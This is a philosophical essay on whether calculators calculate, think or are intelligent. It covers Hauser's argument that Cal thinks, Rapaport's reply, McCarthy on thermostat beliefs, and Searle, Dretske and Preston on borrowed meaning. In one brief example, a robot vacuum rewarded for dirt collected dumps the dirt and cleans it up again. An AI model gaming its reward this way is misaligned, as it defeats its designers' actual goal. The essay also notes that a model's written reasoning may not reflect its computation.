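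*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, October 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system with limited resources to acquire, compress and use "useful internal structure". Structure is useful if it carries information about the parts of the world that matter to the system's goals or survival. Djordjevic measures efficiency and reach separately. Efficiency is the useful structure gained divided by the energy lost in gaining it, and reach is the average chance of success over a range of environments. A system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero but "not zero intelligence", because it keeps its structure and its reach.

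His example has three simple agents. Each sees two binary digits, of which only the first indicates the right action.

| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Correct in training | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Memorizes all four cases | 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Remembers only the irrelevant digit | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The agent with the rule and the agent with the table perform equally well in training. Their performance differs only when Djordjevic adds more irrelevant digits, which make the table much less useful.

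Like the rule-learner after training, a calculator holds a compact rule for adding and learns nothing more. Djordjevic can exclude it for its small reach, which is the old complaint about narrowness, or because it isn't an adaptive system. But he allows useful structure to be "learned or evolved", so an animal could have gained its structure without learning. It is hard to see why evolved structure should count if structure built in a factory doesn't.

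### Cheap adaptation

Requiring adaptation excludes the calculator but admits some unexpected devices, such as thermostats that learn how long a house takes to warm up and start the heating earlier on cold mornings. These thermostats change through experience, which no ordinary calculator does. Wang can exclude them because they aren't open to new kinds of task. Chollet's formula scores them higher than the calculator but still close to zero, because their designers supplied almost the whole solution and left only a number or two for the thermostat to learn.

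The immune system is harder to exclude. It has a limited number of cells, must act before an infection spreads, copes with molecules that none of the body's ancestors ever met, and responds faster the second time it meets them. It therefore seems to meet all of Wang's conditions. But it improves its antibodies through random mutations in the cells that make them, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the invader then multiply. This is a form of evolution, which Wang excludes, but it happens within a single lifetime, as he requires, so his definition gives no clear answer.

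A proposal from August 2026 welcomes cases like this. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that finished answers are only traces of it. They describe seven features of this activity:

1. making many attempts and revising them
2. returning to the same material over time
3. tolerating uncertainty instead of settling too early
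4. responding to the material, as a painter does to a canvas
5. judging which problems are worth working on
6. answering to others
7. being changed by practice

They find the same cycle in honeybee swarms choosing a nest, in ant colonies, and even in slime mould, a single cell with no nervous system. Slime mould builds efficient networks by strengthening productive paths, and it avoids places where it has already left slime. In their view, AI agents carry out only some of the features and merely display others. For instance, a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect the computation that produced its answer. They also say that no current agent frames the problem it is solving.

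Richardson and colleagues contrast trial and revision with looking up a stored answer, but an adding circuit does neither. It calculates 7 + 5 with a rule that gives the right answer the first time. A person who is fluent at sums does the same, and it would be strange to say that making mistakes would show more intelligence.

Division is a harder case for Richardson and colleagues, because many calculators do it by trial and error. To divide 17 by 5, the circuit keeps subtracting 5, which leaves 12, then 7, then 2, then −3. Because the last result is negative, the circuit corrects the overshoot by adding 5 back, and records an answer of 3 with 2 left over. Richardson and colleagues would presumably reply that the calculator can't check whether division was the right operation, and that it learns nothing from the correction. Both points are true, and the calculator will subtract one 5 too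 many again the next time it divides 17 by 5.

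## The argument that a calculator thinks

People who would not call a calculator intelligent still say that it adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. Larry Hauser based an argument on this way of speaking. He presented it at a philosophy conference in Chicago in April 1991, where William Rapaport replied. Both papers later appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*, Rapaport's as *Because mere calculating isn't thinking* (1993).

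Hauser nicknamed his calculator Cal. The argument that Hauser and Rapaport discuss is very short:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

Hauser uses "thinking" to mean having at least some mental properties, such as seeing, believing or wanting, and "calculating" to mean doing arithmetic, including percentages and square roots. He claims that anything that calculates also thinks, but he allows that some things think without calculating, such as his cat, Mary Jane, who knows where her food bowl is but can't add.

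Hauser's argument concludes that Cal thinks, not that it is intelligent. In his later article for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes intelligence as "the capacity to think extensively and well". Thinking well mostly means getting things right, and speed helps. Thinking extensively means thinking about many kinds of things in many ways. If Cal thinks at all, it thinks well but hardly extensively, so someone could accept Hauser's conclusion and still doubt that Cal thinks extensively enough to be intelligent.

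### Hauser's rule

Some arguments look valid but fail because a word changes meaning partway through. For example, bats are mammals and a cricketer holds a bat, but she isn't holding a mammal. Hauser's critics think "calculates" changes meaning in a similar way, and that Cal doesn't do what people do when they calculate. These critics have to say what is missing from what Cal does.

Hauser judges their answers by applying the same standards to people and machines. A standard is unacceptable if it then implies that people don't think or leaves us unable to tell whether they do. Applying it only to machines would be cheating, because it would assume that machines are different.

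A critic might object that nothing really calculates unless it consciously experiences calculating. Hauser replies that we must use some standard other than consciousness to decide who thinks. Each of us can observe consciousness only in our own case, so if it were our standard, we should have serious doubts about whether other people think, and we don't.

The part of the rule that protects people from exclusion is hard to fault, and Wang requires something similar of definitions of intelligence. The part about being able to tell is weaker, because what something is can differ from the signs people use to detect it. A doctor may suspect appendicitis because of pain and fever, but the disease is an inflamed appendix. Similarly, thinking might require experience even though we recognise it by behaviour.

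Consciousness might even pass Hauser's rule. Someone who knows that she is conscious when she adds can see that other people have similar brains and describe similar experiences, which is a good reason to believe they are conscious too. She has no such reason to believe that Cal is conscious. Hauser could object that she is generalising from a single case, but most people draw the same conclusion about cats, even though cats can't describe their experiences.

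A better reply to the critic is that some thinking may involve no experience. Rapaport regards felt experience as a side effect of how a mental process is built, so the process could occur without it. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) also assumes that thinking can be entirely nonconscious. When an adult fluent in arithmetic sees 7 + 5, the answer comes to mind without any steps she could describe. If producing the answer is thinking, that thinking is probably not conscious, though she is conscious of the result.

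### Only doing what we tell it

Another common objection is that computers have no will of their own. Hauser asks how the objector knows that people do. Looking inward could tell her only about herself, and not even that if it isn't good evidence. She also has to show that some human acts are free in a way that nothing a computer does could be.

Rapaport adds that if the objection is that a machine's construction limits what it can do, our construction limits us too. If the objection is that machines are predictable, he points to a feature of many calculators that manuals often leave out. Pressing 3, then ×, then = repeatedly displays 9, 27, 81 and so on. This may surprise the calculator's owner, but it doesn't mean the calculator has a will.

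Setting one's own problems is a more modest kind of autonomy, and an outside observer can check for it. People do this, and so do cats when they decide to investigate a cupboard. Cal never does, so this standard excludes it without breaking Hauser's rule. But the workers who did Prony's additions didn't choose their sums either, and they were certainly calculating. They could set themselves other problems when they went home, but an objection based on that is about their other abilities rather than how they calculated.

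### Sparky

Apart from the objection that a calculator's symbols mean nothing to it, Hauser takes the objection from unity most seriously. Its oldest form, which goes back at least to Plato, holds that a mind has no parts. Rapaport finds this vague and outdated. A stronger form holds that nothing thinks, or perhaps even calculates, unless it has enough connected mental abilities. This requires less than Descartes's universal instrument, but it still excludes Hauser's calculator, Cal.

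Hauser replies by imagining a laptop called Sparky that can run many programs, including one that follows Cal's procedure exactly. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't when both take the same steps to the same answer. Anyone who says so should explain which extra abilities matter, how many are needed and, above all, why adding requires them. Hauser quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who observed that we don't deny that someone can love just because they can't do differential calculus.

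Hauser then extends the argument to people, claiming that if a person could follow Cal's procedure by hand, and would be calculating if she did, then Cal is calculating too. She could add 7 and 5, for example, by applying the full adder's rules to each column of 1s and 0s. If she knows that these are binary numbers, she is obviously calculating. But if nobody has told her that the marks stand for numbers, she might think she is filling in a pattern, and it is much less obvious that she is calculating, even though she takes the same steps and gets the same marks. The steps alone therefore don't show that Cal is calculating as easily as Hauser suggests.

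Sparky is more convincing against someone who admits that the laptop calculates. It doesn't help much against someone who denies that either machine does.

### Minimal and maximal thinking

When Rapaport first read Hauser's paper, he thought Hauser was obviously wrong, but his colleagues then convinced him that Hauser was right. In his reply, he explains both reactions by distinguishing two senses of "think". Minimal thinking is having at least one mental ability. Maximal thinking is having all or most of them, which Rapaport treats as roughly equivalent to passing the Turing test.

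He considers Hauser's argument sound for minimal thinking, since someone who is adding is certainly thinking in that sense. But he finds this conclusion unexciting and compares it to the claim that thermostats have beliefs, which he also accepts in a very weak sense of "belief".

Rapaport says the argument fails for maximal thinking because not everything that calculates thinks. A machine could do arithmetic but fail the Turing test, or pass the test without being able to do arithmetic. Cal also lacks a wider theory of arithmetic. It can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers, and it doesn't know what adding is. He thinks more abilities could "promote" Cal's calculating to maximal thinking.

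He also considers whether "calculating" might mean computing of any kind. That would make Hauser's argument worse, because the chip in a washing machine computes and so would also count as thinking. Rapaport believes that all thinking is computing, but it doesn't follow that all computing is thinking.

Hauser and Rapaport agreed in 1991 that a computer would think if it ran a suitable AI program, including one for calculating, and passed the Turing test. Language models have since passed versions of that test, so by this standard some machines may already think in the fullest sense. *Searle's Chinese Box* (Hauser 1997) separates the claim that computers could think from the bolder claim that some already do. Hauser meant his calculator example to establish the bolder claim without language models, using a machine that most people already owned.

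### From a calculator to a piece of paper

If one mental ability is enough for minimal thinking, the next question is how small that ability can be. Rapaport imagines a series of ever simpler devices:

- Cal Jr. can add but can't subtract, multiply or divide.
- MiniCal can add only 2 and 3.
- MicroCal is a card that reads "2 + 3 =" on the front and "5" on the back. Rapaport says people attribute it to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.
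- NanoCal is a piece of paper with "2 + 3 = 5" written on it.

Rapaport then asks about a book of mathematical tables, the text of Cal's program and an encyclopedia. Hauser's argument implies that Cal Jr. thinks. Rapaport is less sure about MiniCal, but says a follower of Hauser could accept that it thinks too. By the end of the series, he is tempted to say that he has crossed a boundary, which he tentatively puts between physical devices that run programs and static things such as printed texts.

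This explains why the paper doesn't think, but it puts MiniCal on the same side as Cal. The simplest way to build MiniCal would be to wire a button to a display that lights up "5", and a doorbell does about as much. What MiniCal lacks is a rule that covers many sums. The difference between running and standing still is therefore separate from the difference between a rule and a stored answer:

| | Rule for many sums | Ready-made answers |
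|---|---|---|
| Runs | Cal, Cal Jr. | MiniCal with one wired answer |
| Does nothing by itself | Text of Cal's program | Card, printed sum, book of tables |

Block's imaginary conversation machine would belong in the same box as MiniCal, because it runs but only fetches stored lines. If calculating means working out an answer by following a rule, only the devices in the top left box calculate.

Hauser can therefore deny that MiniCal calculates, in which case his argument doesn't apply to it. This is a better response than accepting that MiniCal thinks. He would still face borderline cases, such as a machine that handles only single digits and works out some answers while looking up the rest. But an unclear boundary doesn't mean there is no difference between calculating and looking up answers. Rapaport makes a similar point about life, since people are clearly alive even though biologists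 can argue about whether viruses are.

### Do many programs make one mind?

Rapaport argues that even if one ability makes a minimal thinker, a machine with thousands of programs isn't well on the way to maximal thinking. He says that many of Sparky's programs, such as its word processor, don't give it a mental ability, and that the programs are unrelated, so together they don't make one mind.

He then imagines a program he calls "Lotus 1-2-3-∞", after a popular spreadsheet. It combines a calculator, word processor, database, email program and endless others, which share their data freely. He says that perhaps Sparky could then be said to think.

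Sharing data doesn't seem to be enough. A phone's calendar can pass an address to its map, but neither app can assess whether the appointment is a good idea. Suppose six friends get a restaurant bill for £84 and one has forgotten his wallet. Another realises that five people have to pay, divides 84 by 5 and asks for £16.80 each. If the bill had been £840, she would have suspected a misplaced decimal point before dividing. She uses her knowledge of restaurants and friends both to set up the sum and to check it. A calculator in a collection of separate apps would divide £840 by five without checking whether the bill was plausible.

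But requiring everything to be connected would be too strict. Rapaport mentions the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that parts of the human mind work as separate modules. In one illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other outwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so her knowledge doesn't reach the part of her mind that judges length by eye. If a single mind had to have all its information available everywhere, people wouldn't have single minds, so the standard would fail under Hauser's rule.

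A reasonable standard would require a system's abilities to often assign tasks to one another and correct the results. An ordinary phone with many apps does very little of this, so it is at best a collection of minimal thinkers. A language model that chooses when to use a calculator and detects implausible answers does considerably more.

In his own Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Hauser is more generous to disconnected abilities. He compares them to those of savants, people with one extraordinary skill and severe difficulties elsewhere, and says we should call them genuine intelligence, "albeit piecemeal and low-level". The comparison supports his view less than it seems to, because a savant who can multiply large numbers also has a mind that does other things, such as recognising his mother and wanting food.

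### A lake and a glass

One of Hauser's two answers to Rapaport was that minimal thinking is more exciting than Rapaport believes, because Dretske and the philosopher John Searle deny that calculators have even one mental ability. Hauser finds their denial as amazing as Descartes's denial that cats really see and want things.

Hauser's other answer is that Rapaport mistook a difference of degree for a difference of meaning. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. If thinking comes in degrees, with calculators near one end and people at the other, then "thinks" should mean the same thing across that range. Hauser adds that anyone who says a word has two meanings has to prove it.

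Hauser is probably right that Rapaport's scale doesn't by itself make "think" ambiguous. But some words apply only when there is enough of something. A child with a coin and a banker both have money in the same sense, but only the banker is rich. "Intelligent" seems to work more like "rich" than like "has money", and Hauser allows in his encyclopedia article that real intelligence might have to reach some threshold. So Cal could think in the same sense that people do and still not be intelligent.

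The comparison also gives no reason to believe that Cal thinks at all. It only explains how Cal could think a little while people think a lot.

Hauser also objects that maximal thinking excludes cats. No cat could pass the Turing test, so if thinking as people do requires passing it, Mary Jane doesn't think that way. This is a strong objection to making the Turing test a requirement for thinking. It is less of a problem for Rapaport's scale, which can put cats somewhere in the middle. Rapaport's later work, *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), also leaves room for them. In it, Rapaport prefers "cognition" to "intelligence" as the name for what AI studies, treats thinking as just one kind of cognition, and suggests that elephants are intelligent in ways that people are not.

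### Which premise is weaker

Hauser and Rapaport disagree about which premise the objections target. Rapaport thinks it must be the claim that calculating is thinking, because he considers it obvious that Cal calculates. Hauser considers it obvious that calculating is thinking, and he spends most of his paper defending the claim that Cal calculates.

Some later writers, not necessarily answering Hauser, do deny that machines calculate. James Fetzer's *Thinking and computing* argues that computers can't even compute without the people who use them, because what they do becomes problem-solving only when someone interprets it. *What are Computers (if they're not Thinking Things)?* (Preston, 2012) regards computers as machines that replace a human activity, giving the result without the activity that used to produce it. Preston thinks an accident of language misleads us. "Computer" once meant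 a person, and if the machines had been called "EDMs", for electronic digital machines, we would naturally say that computers use EDMs.

Preston lists pocket calculators with mousetraps, which catch mice, and dishwashers, which wash dishes. But a dishwasher really does wash dishes, although it doesn't scrub them as a person would, and it seems just as natural to say that a calculator really does add. Preston also argues that a computer's work breaks down into purely mechanical steps, while even the simplest human actions are about something. This test might rule out thinking in people too, because what happens in a brain presumably breaks down into the activity of cells, and no single cell thinks about anything.

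In *Can Calculators Add?* (2021), Philip Goff questions whether calculators really add. The philosopher Saul Kripke invented an operation, "quadding", that gives the same answers as adding until the numbers get large, and then always gives 5. If the difference appears only with numbers too long for the display, every answer a calculator shows fits quadding as well as adding. Alex Popescu, commenting on Goff's post, replied that we have more evidence than the answers. We could look for it in the circuit, though an eight-digit circuit contains no instructions for a ninth digit. Goff raises the same doubt about brains, since nobody lives long enough to add every pair of numbers. By Hauser's rule, the doubt therefore can't count against calculators alone.

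So Cal probably does calculate, in the ordinary sense in which dishwashers wash. The argument then depends on the claim that everything that calculates in that sense thinks, which is much less obvious than Hauser supposes. It seems obvious because the calculating we know best is our own, and people are usually thinking when they do sums. The claim that arithmetic takes intelligence seemed obvious for the same reason.

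A point that Gottlieb and colleagues make about language models gives a reason to doubt Hauser's argument. Seeing involves inference, because the light reaching the eye leaves open what is out there. A person's visual system makes these inferences, and nobody thinks that she makes them herself. For example, it judges distance from the slight difference between the images in her two eyes, which would be a trigonometry problem in a textbook. It would be strange to call her visual system a thinker because of this. Hauser could accept that it thinks minimally, but then minimal thinking happens wherever something in the body keeps count, and his conclusion is even less exciting than Rapaport said.

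Gottlieb and colleagues understand thinking as movement between thoughts. They discuss a theory by the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in which even an automatic movement can count as an inference, as long as a formal rule built into the system produces it. An adding circuit has a rule built in. But the theory applies only to movement between mental states, so it can't establish that Cal's voltages are mental states.

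Preston has a better explanation of what Cal lacks. He argues that mental descriptions come in groups. If we seriously say that someone believes something, it must at least make sense to ask what she expects, hopes or regrets. Someone who works out that she owes £16.80 can doubt the figure, resent it or remember that she paid last time. None of this makes sense for Cal, but a simpler version does for a cat, which can want to go out, expect the door to open and be disappointed when it doesn't. So this version of the unity objection can exclude the calculator without excluding Mary Jane.

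It also gives at least part of the explanation that Hauser demanded when he introduced Sparky. Other abilities matter because they help turn a step in a procedure into a thought. For example, a parrot and a farmer can both say "It's going to rain", but only the farmer will bring in the hay.

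## Why "whatever helps me think" is too thin a definition

Defining a thing as intelligent if it helps someone think is too thin, meaning the definition has so few conditions that things nobody calls intelligent satisfy it. People who disagree about whether a calculator has thoughts usually agree that it helps its owner think, so it would count as intelligent. But a printed table of sums would count too.

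Nobody seems to defend exactly this definition, though several people have come near it. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, looked for ways to help people with hard problems. He listed four kinds of aid: physical objects, language, methods and training. The objects include things designed for comfort, so a good chair would count. He borrowed the phrase "intelligence amplification" from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, after first rejecting it, but he didn't call the aids intelligent. He thought the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of a trained person and her aids, and that the aids were only the amplifier.

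*My pencil and I are more clever than I am* (O'Toole, 2022) looks into a remark that the philosopher Karl Popper attributed to Albert Einstein. Whoever said it first, the cleverness it describes belongs to the person and the pencil together, not to the pencil alone.

Willison (2023), in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, meant the comparison as practical advice, though it can also sound like a claim about intelligence. People were using ChatGPT as a search engine and getting invented facts, so he suggested giving it a text and asking for a summary or a rewrite. The comparison doesn't settle whether language models are intelligent. Someone who thinks calculators are stupid will hear it as a put-down, while Hauser could take it as a compliment. Willison acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Andy Baio pointed out to him that a calculator always gives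 the same answer to the same sum, and Anthony Bucci that it has a well-defined set of uses, while a chatbot's are open-ended.

*What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025) comes closest to the thin definition. Vastola imagines an enormous book that gives the best response to any situation, from an unsolved problem in mathematics to a break-up. He considers it "obviously" intelligent, because anybody who followed its advice could do amazing things. No such book could exist, so he defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals under constraints such as limited space, time and energy. He says these constraints make rulebooks less interesting than people, but he doesn't say that rulebooks lack intelligence, and he accepts that almost anything is intelligent to some extent.

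### Coffee, and thinkers who help nobody

Coffee, pencils, a night's sleep and a quiet room all help people think, but nobody calls them intelligent. Defining intelligence as "whatever helps me think" therefore departs from ordinary use much further than a definition that adds only calculators to the things people already call intelligent.

The definition also leaves out thinkers who help nobody else think. A mathematician stranded on an island might prove a theorem and die before telling anyone. A con man may be very clever at stopping his victims from thinking clearly. A defender could reply that both of them help themselves think. But if thinking counts as helping oneself think, the definition amounts to little more than "thinkers are intelligent" and doesn't explain what makes something a thinker.

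Another problem with "whatever helps me think" is that it depends on who "me" is. A calculator helps an accountant but may hinder a child learning her times tables. The same calculator would then be intelligent for the accountant and not for the child, although its circuit does the same thing for both. Intelligence doesn't seem to depend on other people in the way fame does, since the proof on the island was just as good with nobody to read it.

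### Mass applies to everything too

Another objection is that the definition is trivial. We can't use a word that covers nearly everything to sort things or predict what they will do. A parcel labeled "helps people think" could hold a dictionary, a bag of coffee or a pair of earplugs.

Taken literally, the criticism that "whatever helps me think" is too thin a definition is too strong, because the definition does exclude some things. Loud noise and toothache, for example, don't help most people think.

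More importantly, a concept can apply to everything and still be useful, as long as we can usefully measure how much of it each thing has. Every physical body has mass, so nobody learns anything from hearing that a parcel has mass. But someone who hears that its mass is 3 kilograms can estimate the postage and judge whether a child could carry it. That one number predicts many different things, and it doesn't depend on who weighs the parcel.

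A measure of help with thinking is easy to invent, but it would predict very little about other people or other tasks. Suppose someone does twenty long multiplications in ten minutes on paper, nine after a cup of coffee and two with a calculator. The coffee saves one minute and the calculator saves eight. On a crossword, the calculator would save no time, while the coffee might save some. Reading glasses would help more than either for anyone who couldn't see the page without them. These figures would be useful to someone equipping an office, but they measure usefulness, which already has its own word.

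Ashby's own definition of intelligence, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence* gives as "appropriate selection", is easier to turn into a measure. It depends partly on how much information goes into a choice, which we can count in bits, with each bit halving the number of options. An eight-digit calculator picks the right sum from about 200 million possible ones, a selection of about 28 bits. Coffee selects nothing, so it scores zero.

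This is an improvement, but the number of bits depends on how many options there are, not on how hard it is to find the right one. A chess player who finds the best of 30 legal moves makes a selection of only about 5 bits, and few people would conclude from this that adding takes more intelligence than chess.

Ashby also meant something stricter by "amplifying intelligence" than Engelbart did. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, the power of selection has to grow beyond the intelligence of whatever controls the process. A chess program can be no better than its programmer if she lists every good move for it, but it can overtake her if it examines more moves than she could and remembers what worked. A calculator falls somewhere between these two kinds of program, because its designers supplied the method but not the answers.

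### Three beliefs for a thermostat

Someone could defend a wide use of "intelligent" by treating intelligence as a matter of degree, as Hauser treats thinking. John McCarthy takes this approach to belief in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He maintains that even a simple thermostat has beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and a goal (that the room should be OK). The thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it has beliefs.

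Searle made fun of this. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his all-time favourite exaggerated claim for the computer and says he admires McCarthy's courage. McCarthy had admitted that the example was partly a provocation, but his conditions were stricter than the joke suggests. He considered it legitimate to say that a machine believes something if this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Such a statement gives information only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from its other states, or from the states of other machines. He therefore preferred not to attribute beliefs to stones, because they don't change or behave. He also found it hard to attribute any to cars, though cars are more complicated than thermostats.

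McCarthy found this way of talking useful at home. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold. In fact, the heating system had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. He therefore needed a plumber, rather than the new thermostat that a mistaken belief would have required.

The same kind of talk occasionally helps with calculators. A student who enters the sine of 30 degrees on a scientific calculator expects 0.5 but may get −0.988. "It thinks you mean radians," her teacher says, referring to another unit for angles. This distinguishes the calculator's current state from the one she wanted, so she knows which setting to change. By McCarthy's standard, it seems legitimate to attribute this one belief to the calculator, though it would be Rapaport's minimal thinking at most.

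But this doesn't make the thin definition adequate. The beliefs McCarthy ascribes to a machine explain what the machine itself does, while the help that coffee gives explains what the drinker does. His descriptions are also useful because they are specific. Telling the student "It thinks you mean radians" is more useful than saying "it has beliefs", which isn't worth saying.

In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), McCarthy accepts that if people had only thermostats to think about, they wouldn't bother with the concept of belief. Similarly, people who only ever needed zero and one wouldn't bother with the concept of number. Zero and one are worth counting as numbers because they follow the same rules of arithmetic as larger numbers. Nobody has a theory of helping people think that applies the same rules to coffee, calculators and teachers, so calling coffee very slightly intelligent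 adds nothing.

### Using a word widely on purpose

A writer could also say that she is using "intelligent" in a wide sense for a particular purpose, as AI researchers already do with "agent". Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a standard AI textbook, applies "agent" to anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. *Agents and Environments*, from another textbook, includes a worm, a lamp and a corporation among its examples.

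Russell and Norvig say that one could view a calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when it receives "2 + 2 =", but they think this "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". They regard "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of sorting everything into agents and non-agents, so they care whether the word is useful in a given case. I2AI's *Environments & Agents*, a page of course notes, gives the answer "technically yes" for the calculator but warns that this description "provides no design leverage".

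Viewing a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent is useful because its designer then has to decide what counts as doing well. If she chooses the amount of dirt it collects, the robot could do best by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, so she would do better to reward it for a clean floor. Viewing a calculator as an agent teaches us nothing similar, because doing well just means showing the right answer, and the adding circuit already explains how it does that.

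The AI researcher Rich Sutton applies a similar standard to goals. As Matuschak explains in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton thinks we should say that a thing has a goal when this is a useful way to understand its behaviour. On his account, the description has to help an observer understand the thing itself. Coffee may help her understand other things, but describing it as having goals doesn't help her understand coffee.

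In Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, Carson Johnston tries out a deliberately undemanding definition of intelligence as the capacity to carry out functions "flexibly and adaptively" through interaction with an environment. She wants to discuss people, animals and machines in the same terms, which she thinks may help with AI policy and design. On this definition, a system with only one function has some intelligence if it performs that function flexibly and adaptively. Johnston admits that the definition may be too undemanding to be useful. Even so, helping someone think isn't enough to meet it, and an ordinary calculator probably fails because it always adds in the same way.

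The thin definition could also have a purpose. A head teacher deciding how to spend money might want to compare calculators, quieter classrooms and better chairs, and she would need a word for everything on her list of things that help pupils think. Engelbart needed a similar word and chose "augmentation means". That would suit her better than "intelligent", which would mislead parents if she used it to describe pencils. Her definition also wouldn't help a parent who wondered whether calculators are intelligent, because he would want to know something about calculators and would learn only that they were on her list.

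### Doing one of the steps

A more promising change is to require the thing to perform a step of the reasoning, not just make the reasoning easier. Engelbart similarly distinguished between processes that happen entirely inside a person, processes that an artifact carries out without human intervention, and processes that combine the two.

Suppose seven friends have rented a house for £1,204, and one of them is working out what each person owes. Coffee may help her concentrate, but she still has to do the division herself. A calculator does that part of the work for her, giving £172 each. The stricter definition therefore includes the calculator but excludes coffee, sleep and a quiet room, which only enable her to think.

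Pencil and paper are a closer case. When she divides 12 by 7, she gets 1 with 5 left over, and she writes down the 5 before moving on to the next digit. The paper saves her from having to remember the 5, which would be part of the work if she were dividing in her head. But if storing a number counts as a step, then scrap paper is intelligent. It seems better to say that a step must produce something new, and the paper only holds what she wrote on it. A printed table doesn't perform the step either, because someone else has already done it.

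An abacus is harder to classify. The user has to know how to carry to add 5 to 7, but she can add 2 to 1 by pushing up two more beads and reading off 3, even if she didn't already know the sum. The beads contribute about as much to the addition as two piles of pebbles do when someone pushes them together, which is very little or nothing.

Something may clearly perform a step in thinking without being intelligent. Engelbart thought that human intelligence ultimately comes from how individual nerve cells respond to signals, but no single nerve cell is intelligent.

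It is also unclear what makes something a step of reasoning. Suppose a cat walks across the calculator and happens to press the keys for 1,204 ÷ 7. The display shows 172, and the circuit does exactly what it did for the seven friends, but nobody has reasoned about anything. When the woman pressed the same keys, the division was a step in her reasoning because she, not the calculator, had a bill to share and had decided to divide.

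The stricter definition therefore has to say whose reasoning the step belongs to. If the reasoning is the woman's, the calculator can contribute to it without being intelligent. If it belongs to her and the calculator together, as Engelbart's account suggests, then the pair is intelligent, but that doesn't make the calculator intelligent any more than it does the pencil. This view also raises the worry that her mind would extend into her notebooks and the internet. Performing a step is a direct reason to call the calculator intelligent only if the reasoning is the calculator's own, which is hard to believe when a cat can start the calculation by accident.

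## Tool or faculty: who does the adding?

The woman used her calculator to work out what seven friends owed. Many people would call the calculator a tool because only she had a bill to share. A tool is something a thinker uses to get a result, after setting the problem herself and before deciding what the result means. A faculty is a thinker's standing mental capacity, which works together with her other capacities. The woman's ability to divide is a faculty because she has it even when she isn't using it, and she can combine it with her memory of who had the big bedroom.

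This distinction gives people an argument for excluding the calculator:

1. Intelligence belongs to things that have faculties.
2. A calculator is a tool.
3. A tool has no faculties, so any intelligence involved in using it is the user's.

The argument doesn't depend on arithmetic being easy, so it would also exclude a machine that did much harder mathematics. It also explains why people praise an accountant and not her calculator. But it is nearly circular. If only thinkers have faculties, the third premise assumes that no tool is a thinker, which is what Hauser and Rapaport were arguing about. The argument needs a separate reason to believe that the user does the adding.

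### Adding with a machine

Fred Dretske argued in *Machines and the Mental* (1985), which Hauser quotes and answers, that a machine's symbols mean numbers only to us, so we do the adding, with the machine's help. *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (Dretske, 1986) separates what agents do with instruments from what the instruments do. For example, a gardener digs with a spade, while the spade only cuts the soil. A calculator moves around electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings, so in Dretske's view it doesn't even do arithmetic. He thinks a symbol carries information only if it has some relevance for whatever is manipulating it. A "12" on the display has no such relevance for the calculator, though it does for someone expecting twelve guests.

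The symbols have meaning only because someone interprets them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality or, more plainly, borrowed meaning. A printed "12" has borrowed meaning too, but a thought about twelve guests doesn't seem to need an interpreter.

We can also interpret the circuit that added 7 and 5 as adding different numbers. Engineers usually read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. If someone reads them the other way round, the pattern for 7 (0111) becomes 1000, which is 8, and the pattern for 5 (0101) becomes 1010, which is 10. The carry into the first column changes from 0 to 1, and the output, including the last carry, changes from 01100 (12) to 10011 (19). The same voltages can therefore represent 7 + 5 = 12 or 8 + 10 + 1 = 19, and nothing in the adder makes one reading more correct than the other.

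In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) argues much more generally that we always assign computation to physical objects and never discover it in them. He says that even the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the structure of the program. He admits that a stricter definition, requiring the right causal relations between the program's states, would probably exclude the wall. But that definition wouldn't help us choose between 12 and 19, because both readings fit every causal step in the circuit.

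Searle's better-known argument, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is about understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and some English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, although he doesn't know any Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. He says it understands "exactly nothing", like his car and his adding machine.

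People say that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide. Searle considers this a metaphor that comes naturally because our tools extend our purposes. That may explain why people talk this way, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Even if he is right, the machine may still add, just as the man in his Chinese room produces answers he doesn't understand.

### A result that nobody worked out

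John Preston also thinks that calculators don't calculate, but he doesn't simply conclude that the user does. In *What are Computers (if they're not Thinking Things)?*, he calls computers "replacing-technologies", because they give the result of a human activity without the activity. Not every machine is like this. A nuclear bomb doesn't replace anything people used to do, because no number of people could cause a nuclear explosion with their bare hands. Preston considers describing computers as things people compute with, but warns that even this description may need to be treated with some caution.

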